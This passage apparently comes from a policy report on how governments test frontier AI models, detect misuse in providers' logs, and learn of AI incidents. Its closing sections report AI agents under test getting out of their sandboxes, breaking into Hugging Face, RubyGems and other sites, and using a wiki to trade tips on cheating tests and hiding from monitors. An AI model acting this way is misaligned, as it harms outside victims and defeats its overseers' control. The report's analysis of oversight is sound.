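The NSA director helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this concentration of authority and wants independent research centres to check both decisions. The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, so the NSA is likely to use the models it judges and may want a powerful hacking model for its own work. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but because the benchmark is secret, such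 evidence probably wouldn't be public.

The choice of trusted partners matters commercially as well as for security. A bank or software company with early access to a powerful model can find and fix its own weaknesses before its competitors do. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some. Without them, a rural water utility that wants early access cannot find out how to qualify or, if officials pass it over, whether they had a good reason.

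The White House met the 60-day deadline, according to an official cited in Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But it didn't publish the result. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) reports that Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain the process and provide its current policy on limiting access to advanced models. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

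The White House has since added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. At its first meeting, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It did commission a report from the President's science advisers that will cover biosecurity and control of models as well as cybersecurity, so the government may look beyond hacking.

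### Secret or published results

Some secrecy is easy to defend. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The NSA can test a model against secret attack methods, and it could not explain the results publicly without revealing those methods. Companies may also share more if they know embarrassing results will stay private, which matters a great deal in a voluntary scheme.

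In a letter on 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's public findings help outside researchers build better tests, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together.

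Secret testing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in government systems creates a target for hackers. And hospitals and banks can't use a secret finding to decide whether to use a model.

Much of this disagreement goes away if one specifies what should be secret. There is a strong case for hiding attack code, unpatched flaws and test questions. It is much harder to see what the public gains from a secret framework, or from not knowing whether the government tested a model at all. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI published scores, margins of error and a description of its methods without giving anyone a working attack. It could do the same for an American model, although the developer might be less willing to cooperate next time.

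### How close should the testers be to the White House?

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

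Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes, or decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons on political grounds. Supporters think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June 2026 lend some support to the case for putting a testing body in the White House. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 shortly before the Commerce Department had it taken offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet according to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A tester based in the White House might at least have taken part in the decision.

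Still, the White House was already able to remove a CAISI director after four days and stop the center from publishing. A closer reporting line would make it easier for the White House to influence a finding before it became public. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet the institute regularly publishes its research and test results. CAISI's reporting line would matter less if it could publish without White House permission. Both its access to the President and its freedom to publish are currently at the President's discretion.

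### AISI and the dispute over who tests first

AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department and has no power to demand access to a model. Its influence comes from its staff, budget and contacts. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 the government appointed as AISI's interim director a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic issued with Mythos and Fable. Both companies credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but credit CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out, but developers clearly benefit from letting AISI test their models.

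Events in September 2026 showed how easily this access could stop. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both firms to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

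The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI could still have bought an ordinary account for any publicly sold model and tested its safeguards. But it would have lost the chance to find flaws before release, and probably also access to versions without safeguards.

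A senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason: the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. If a new model can find flaws in federal networks, it makes sense to fix them before more people have the model.

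But those reasons justify a short delay at most. AISI had found flaws that the developers thought worth listing, and missing a flaw that only AISI would have caught would harm Americans too. If the British start only after US testers have taken 30 days, the developer must either delay the release or cut back the British test, and companies under competitive pressure will usually cut back the test. The two agencies could instead test at the same time. They already have a memorandum of understanding, and in July they jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so the question of who should get access first did not arise.

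The American position changed within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions. AISI's December paper on monitoring AI systems is better evidence, because it includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November. So AISI has had early access to at least one major American model since the dispute.

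The terms of that access are less clear, and AISI's position is weaker than it looked in August. AISI needs the company's consent and, in practice, no objection from the US government. A British law requiring companies to submit models would only partly help, because an American developer could face conflicting demands from the two governments or release its model later in Britain than elsewhere.

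### The European Union can insist, with 36 people

The AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) says this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if those documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can request access through the kind of connection that customers' software uses, or through further technical means, including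 the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine.

None of this amounts to approval before release, and a provider can sell a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it. The EU's power to compel access is therefore most useful after a model has reached the market, while CAISI and AISI can get access earlier if the developer is willing.

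*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began. By the end of August the AI Office had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, roughly one for each person in the unit. Some requests concerned safety and security, especially for the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the first six weeks, adds that most went to companies that were not already in informal talks with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

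That order of work seems sensible for a small team. Companies that talk to the office can supply information without a formal demand, and the office can save its legal powers for those that don't. But the developers of the most capable models are also the best at talking to regulators, so they may end up with the lightest scrutiny.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has helped the Commission. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Cornelißen's timeline includes no formal evaluation under Article 92, so the companies may well have given ENISA access by agreement. The access came late, about three months after the US government had ordered Mythos 5 offline. No results from these tests were public in mid-September, and the Commission would not confirm which versions of the models were available in the EU.

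If the AI Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require changes or restrict the model under Article 93. To defend that decision in court, the Commission would need a detailed technical case against a company with far more engineers than the AI Office has. The law allows it to bring in outside experts, but it still needs enough experts of its own to judge their work.

### China checks public services before they open

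China requires a security assessment before some AI services are released to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most general chatbots, its provider must complete the assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules don't cover research systems or tools that a company uses only internally.

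A 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, explains how providers should test their services. The provider, or an assessor it hires, writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines the political system, discrimination and privacy violations. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable. In separate tests, the service has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The last requirement stops a provider from passing by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

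The provider submits the test results with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff follow when they label training data. Officials can put their own questions to the service before they register it, and can later require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. The regulator publishes the names of registered services (346 by the end of March 2025) but not their test results.

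This checks everyday content much more systematically than anything in the United States or Britain. It is also partly a censorship test, and a weak guide to dangerous abilities. A service that gave unacceptable answers to 8 percent of the questions would almost always pass the 90 percent test. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for working attacks on a power grid. The 2024 document mentions malware and biological weapons as risks that providers should watch, but sets no pass mark for them. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 for these kinds of risks and found its safeguards inadequate.

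The rules also apply only when a company offers a service in China, so it is unclear whether they cover a developer that only posts its weights on a foreign download site. Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, the filing system gives Chinese officials no access to the leading American models. Those officials can use what is public elsewhere or what their intelligence services obtain.

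### Other countries

Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea are among the countries with their own AI safety institutes. South Korea's has a basis in the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Several of these institutes belong, with CAISI and AISI, to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has published common practices and open questions for measuring AI. Its members have also run joint tests, which help smaller institutes learn methods they lack the resources to develop alone. Membership gives no institute the right to see an unreleased American model. Institutes still have to ask the developer for access, and after September 2026 they may also wonder whether the US government will object.

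## How can a government detect criminals and foreign states misusing AI models?

Testing can show that a model is able to help hackers, but investigators need traces of real use to find them, and private companies hold most of these traces. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves requests in the provider's usage logs, and an attacker who rents computers leaves a customer record with a cloud company. The victim has the intruder's network traffic and anything the intruder changed. An intelligence agency may have an intercepted message or an informant.

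| Trace | Who holds it | What it can show | How a government gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The model's provider | What the user asked for and what the model did | Voluntary referral, warrant |
| Cloud customer records | The cloud company | Who paid, what they rented, where they connected from | Subpoena, court order |
| Victims' systems | The victim | How the intruder got in and what they took | Consent, breach-reporting laws |
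| Intelligence | Spy agencies and their allies | Who gave the orders and what they want | Already in official hands, but sharing it can expose the source |

In the United States, police usually get logs and customer records under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. They generally need a warrant from a judge to read what a user wrote. They can get a name, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, which requires much less evidence. A provider may also volunteer records if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Congress wrote the act for email and remote storage, so lawyers can still argue about how it applies to conversations with a chatbot. Intelligence agencies work under separate laws, which give foreigners abroad much less protection.

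Other governments often need records from American companies. British police can send orders directly to those companies in serious cases, under an agreement in force since 2022. Countries without such an agreement usually have to ask the US Justice Department for help, which can take months. EU rules on electronic evidence that took effect in August 2026 give a provider ten days to answer an order from another member state. In an emergency the deadline is eight hours, which is longer than some attackers need to complete an attack.

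### How providers monitor their users

Providers rely first on classifiers, programs that score a request, an answer or a whole conversation for signs of harm. A classifier can block an answer at once or flag the account for a person to review. Tips also start investigations. Anthropic says on its page *Threat Intelligence* that it learns of suspicious activity from its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigators review what the user did, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. They sometimes share their findings with governments. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

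The same analysis predicts that a user's requests will become a weaker guide to how dangerous the user is, and that the software attackers build around the model to let it carry out many steps in a row will matter more. A provider sees this software only through the requests it sends.

Banned users can come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after OpenAI had banned it. The operators used ChatGPT to write instructions that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models.

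### Cases from the companies' threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the most serious espionage case, Anthropic connected the users to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa. Its AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

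Anthropic based the attribution on the group's targets and methods, one operator's language and online alias, and the match with earlier public reporting. Outsiders can check part of the account because Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel networks, in July 2026. Anthropic does not say when the group started using Claude or when the company first noticed, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection took days or months.

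In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had spent ten days mapping the operation and had banned accounts as it found them.

Criminals have made detection harder by stealing API keys, the strings of characters that software uses like passwords to connect to a hosted model. Each key is tied to a customer's account, so when a thief uses one, the provider's logs record the activity under an innocent customer's account. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control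 of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Illegal resellers also make users hard to identify, because many buyers can share one account.

Providers sometimes learn of misuse only when an outsider reports it. Anthropic began a review after the research project All Eyes on Wagner told it about a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing daily propaganda for a local radio station. The researchers also helped Anthropic confirm who was involved. Claude had refused the user's requests to name real people as militants, which were meant to get security forces to act against them, but the user switched to anonymous sources and continued.

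A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. One company might be asked to tidy up a translation and another to list journalists, and neither would have much reason to worry.

These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen but poor evidence of how common misuse is, because they cover only what a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. To learn whether misuse is growing, a government would need figures that the reports mostly lack, such as how many accounts the company reviewed and how long each banned account had been active.

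### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that users of a model have 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It produces 99 true alerts and, from the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, about 10,000 false ones. The chance that any given alert is true is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 percent.

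Harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so even a very accurate detector can be wrong in 99 percent of its alerts. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert and reviews alerts for six hours a day, the 10,099 alerts would take one person about 280 working days. A provider with 10 million conversations every day would therefore need about 280 reviewers for this one kind of harm. Each reviewer would find a real case about once every three days, and people who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

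A detector that caught every malicious conversation would add only one more true alert. To make half of the alerts true, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 harmless conversations.

Providers can instead have a slower, more thorough model check the alerts again before a person sees them. If it keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and 1 percent of the false ones, reviewers get 94 true alerts and about 100 false ones, which they could read in a little over 30 hours. But this works only if the two models make different mistakes. Both could easily flag a security teacher who asks about break-ins all day, for example.

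Looking at whole accounts also helps, because an attack usually takes many conversations. If false alarms were random, an innocent user with 50 conversations would have about a one in 50,000 chance of triggering three or more. But the same nurses, novelists and security testers will set off the detector repeatedly, so reviewers will read a great deal of what these people write.

A tip improves the results far more than a better detector does. If information from a victim narrowed the search to 1,000 conversations, of which 100 were malicious, the same detector would give 99 true alerts and about one false one. Governments therefore have a strong reason to start from a suspect, an address or a stolen file instead of searching everyone's conversations. If a provider automatically sent the police every alert from the wide search, about 99 percent of the referrals would concern harmless conversations.

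### What public agencies saw in autumn 2026

Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. For now the tools are also noisy, so defenders can easily notice them.

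In the United States, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, according to its bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

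The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which says the campaigns had begun by October. It lists signs that an AI agent is behind an attack: very fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some attackers leave the name of one popular tool, Artex, in the traffic they send. The FBI also warns that cloud companies reassign network addresses, so a suspicious address may now belong to a harmless customer. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests, as Skinner noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

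Japan has the most detailed numbers. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about ten in September to 52 in October. By 16 October the year's total was 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The article adds that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI.

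The commission's table doesn't record which tools attackers used, so it cannot confirm this. It also counts reports rather than attacks, and a company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same breach. On 13 November a single attack on a Japanese data service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. The figures are also preliminary and leave out reports that finance and telecoms companies make through other ministries.

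A private survey suggests that this kind of attack is becoming more common. Of the 237 breaches MM Research Institute counted in November, 52 were at suppliers of cloud services to businesses. Until the summer, there had been fewer than ten breaches a month at such suppliers. Attackers may be choosing suppliers because AI makes it easier to sort through the data of thousands of companies at once, or because breaking into a supplier has always yielded more than breaking in elsewhere, and the counts fit either explanation.

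The evidence that attackers widely use AI tools is strong, since three agencies in two countries have reported it and each named at least one tool. How much extra harm the tools cause is much less clear. Some attackers would have broken in anyway with older methods, and an ordinary script can also send requests very quickly. But a careful attacker can remove the word "artex" and be missed by any count based on it. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that, as of 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of weaknesses AI was helping to uncover. AI-assisted attacks could still have risen markedly if many attackers had changed tools.

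Regulators could improve these figures cheaply by asking on the breach form whether the victim has confirmed the use of AI, suspects it or does not know. They could also ask providers to check their logs for a sample of the attacks. These steps would show how many attacks were confirmed to have involved AI, though not which ones would have happened without it.

### Identifying cloud customers

Several governments have considered requiring companies that rent out computers to check who their customers are, as banks must. Under these rules, often called "know your customer", the cloud company would verify each customer's name, address and payment details and keep a record for investigators. This could help the police trace attackers who rent machines, whether they use a hosted model or run their own.

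In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department published a proposal in January 2024. Because of a 2023 order by President Biden, the proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. It had not become binding when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's order but not his own, so the department still had a legal basis for requiring companies to identify foreign customers. Unless the department completes the rule, cloud companies decide for themselves how closely to check most customers, subject to other laws such as sanctions.

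Since 2022, India's cyber agency has gone further by requiring data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to keep validated customer details for five years. Several foreign VPN providers removed their servers from the country in response.

Identity checks can also fail. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots passed automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. The same person tricked victims into completing a real identity check and then took over the verified session. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented Amazon machines to search mobile apps for passwords. A verified name on that rental might have led the police to the attacker, or to another victim. The duty would mostly catch careless criminals and raise costs for the others. That may justify it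 for customers who rent large amounts of compute, but it is harder to justify for a student who rents one small machine.

### Open-weight models that attackers run themselves

If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer, no provider sees or logs the requests, and there is no account to ban or company to serve with a warrant. Download records are of little use, because most people who download a popular model do so for ordinary reasons.

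Some uses of open-weight models can still be monitored. Many people use these models through a company that hosts them, which can keep logs and close accounts just as OpenAI can. The largest models also need several expensive chips, so an attacker may have to rent them from a cloud company. That company would know who paid and how many chips they used, but usually not what they asked the model. An attacker with suitable hardware at home leaves no records with either kind of company, so investigators have to rely on the victims' systems, intelligence, informants, and the attacker's computer if they can seize it.

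In June 2026, GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model most capable at hacking, was still months behind the leading hosted models on long attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) therefore went somewhat too far in arguing that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. Criminals also seem to think hosted models are worth some effort. The Russian-speaking criminal with the verified accounts attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.

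Providers' logs will remain useful for as long as hosted models are clearly better for attackers than models they can run themselves. If that lead shrinks, the most careful attackers will switch first, and a government that relies on the logs will no longer detect them. Monitoring at the victim's end works whatever model the attacker uses, so it is the safer investment.

### How much of the logs should officials see?

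People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and companies enter trade secrets. In the base-rate example, reviewers read about 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one. If the reviewers were officials, some users would probably stop asking about addiction or an employer's misconduct. A central government store of logs would attract attackers like those who broke into Japan's data services. Officials given access to find hackers could later use it to look for critics.

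A shortage of staff used to limit that last danger. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a religious affairs intelligence office in China that replaced many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month with the help of an AI assistant. A government with access to everyone's logs would no longer need thousands of people to read them.

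Providers already scan users' conversations with AI models, but government access would expose users to more serious penalties, even if they have already given up much of their privacy. A state can arrest a user, while a provider's main sanction is to close the user's account.

A better argument for wider access is that attackers divide their work among several companies' models, so an agency with all the logs could detect misuse that no single provider can. But providers could get much of the same benefit by exchanging the payment details and network addresses of accounts they have banned, without sharing other users' conversations. Supporters of wider access can fairly object that this would miss an attacker whom no provider had yet noticed.

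They can also argue that warrants are too slow for intrusions that take three hours. American investigators can already require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and a judge on call could shorten the wait. But some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no logs, so there would be no records to preserve.

The case for giving officials fast access to particular accounts is much stronger than the case for giving them access to all the logs. Officials who searched all the logs would get as many false alerts as the providers do, and would know less about how each service normally works. But they can contribute information that providers lack, such as an address from a victim's network or a name from an informant. With that information, the provider can run the narrow search that gives one false alert instead of 10,000.

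This arrangement depends on the provider's effort, because a company that hardly looks for misuse will have little to report. A legislature could require providers to monitor for a short list of grave harms, keep the relevant logs for a fixed period and let an independent auditor test their monitoring with simulated attackers to see how many they catch.

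## How do governments find out about accidents and misconduct at AI companies?

An AI company has more reason to stay quiet about its own accidents than about a hacker among its customers, because reporting an accident may lead to lawsuits and investigations, while reporting a hacker means losing an account. Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into outside systems they weren't meant to access. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how governments learn of such accidents and how long it takes.

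### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they used, about 700 of which attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

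OpenAI had several earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The people leading that response did not understand the significance of the messages. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

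Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, having already told law enforcement, but did not yet know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started a new investigation. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

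In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) cited a source who described another target, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. In early August OpenAI disclosed that the agents had broken into its own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The full report followed on 26 August.

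### The Graz wiki and RubyGems

From May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a Graz-based German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board for roughly two months. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents wrote between 15,000 and 18,000 entries, depending on who counted, and traded tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

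Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, found the entries in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Reuters first reported the story on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Someone at the company may have known even earlier. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI appeared on the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008.

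The RubyGems case took even longer to explain. On 12 May, RubyGems, the public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, suspended new accounts during an attack. According to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, it was unclear at the time what the attackers had tried to steal from the staff. On 11 September, 122 days later, three of the wiki researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents.

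Their evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and they used tricks similar to those of the wiki agents, which OpenAI had by then admitted were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similar tricks more convincing than the "oai" labels. The agents also tried to steal API keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

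Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says it had given the agents benign tasks. That is plausible, since many of the packages were collecting public documents from British government websites. But about 2,000 unwanted packages do the same damage to RubyGems whatever the agents were asked to do. OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. The researchers said the company had never told RubyGems of its role. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the other two incidents, or it knew and kept quiet.

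### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. The next day, it found three of the four break-ins that had occurred during its misconfigured exercises. On 27 July it told the victims it could reach, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In the most damaging case, the fictional target of an exercise shared its name with a real company, and Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious package that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic revealed the fourth incident later, CBS News reported.

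Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but by then about three months had passed since the earliest incident, in April. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. In its account, Anthropic mentions informing the victims, its testing partner and the site that hosted the malicious package, but does not mention informing any government agency.

| | Start | Who found it | When the company knew | When the public learned | When governments learned |
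|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | Warning signs from late May, link made on 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Police by 16 July |
| DseWiki | May | Outside researchers | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September | European Commission by 7 September |
| RubyGems | May | RubyGems (the attack), outside researchers (the link to OpenAI) | Not established | 12 May (the attack), 11 September (the link) | No public date |
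| Anthropic's first three cases | April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | No public date |

### How well does self-reporting work?

Of the cases in the table, only Anthropic's first three became public because the company itself went looking. Anthropic looked because of OpenAI's announcement, which came five days after Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as Anthropic's victims missed theirs, all of this might have stayed hidden for much longer. Hugging Face uses AI models to search its security data for intruders, but a water utility or a school wiki usually has nothing like that.

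OpenAI said it stayed silent about the wiki because it considered the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that a model departs from what people intend, similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the wiki did not belong in the Hugging Face report because the two were unrelated. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company added that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised to publish one. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI calls the claim about its legal team false.

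The distinction between a research finding and a security incident fits this case badly, because the agents were writing on someone else's website and working around its moderator. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considers their tampering with the site a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes. The distinction is reasonable in general, since models often misbehave in training and companies don't need to announce every instance.

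There are better reasons to delay a public announcement briefly. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and victims should hear before journalists do. Anthropic still withholds most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. These reasons hardly apply to a confidential report to a regulator, which a company can send while its engineers are still working on the fix.

In September, after these reports, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By 8 November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. A voluntary pact can start sooner than a law, and companies may speak more freely when a report cannot lead to a fine. But without monitoring, officials cannot distinguish a company that has had no incidents from one that has not searched its logs. Even an honest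 company can miss its own incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did for months.

### What the law requires companies to report

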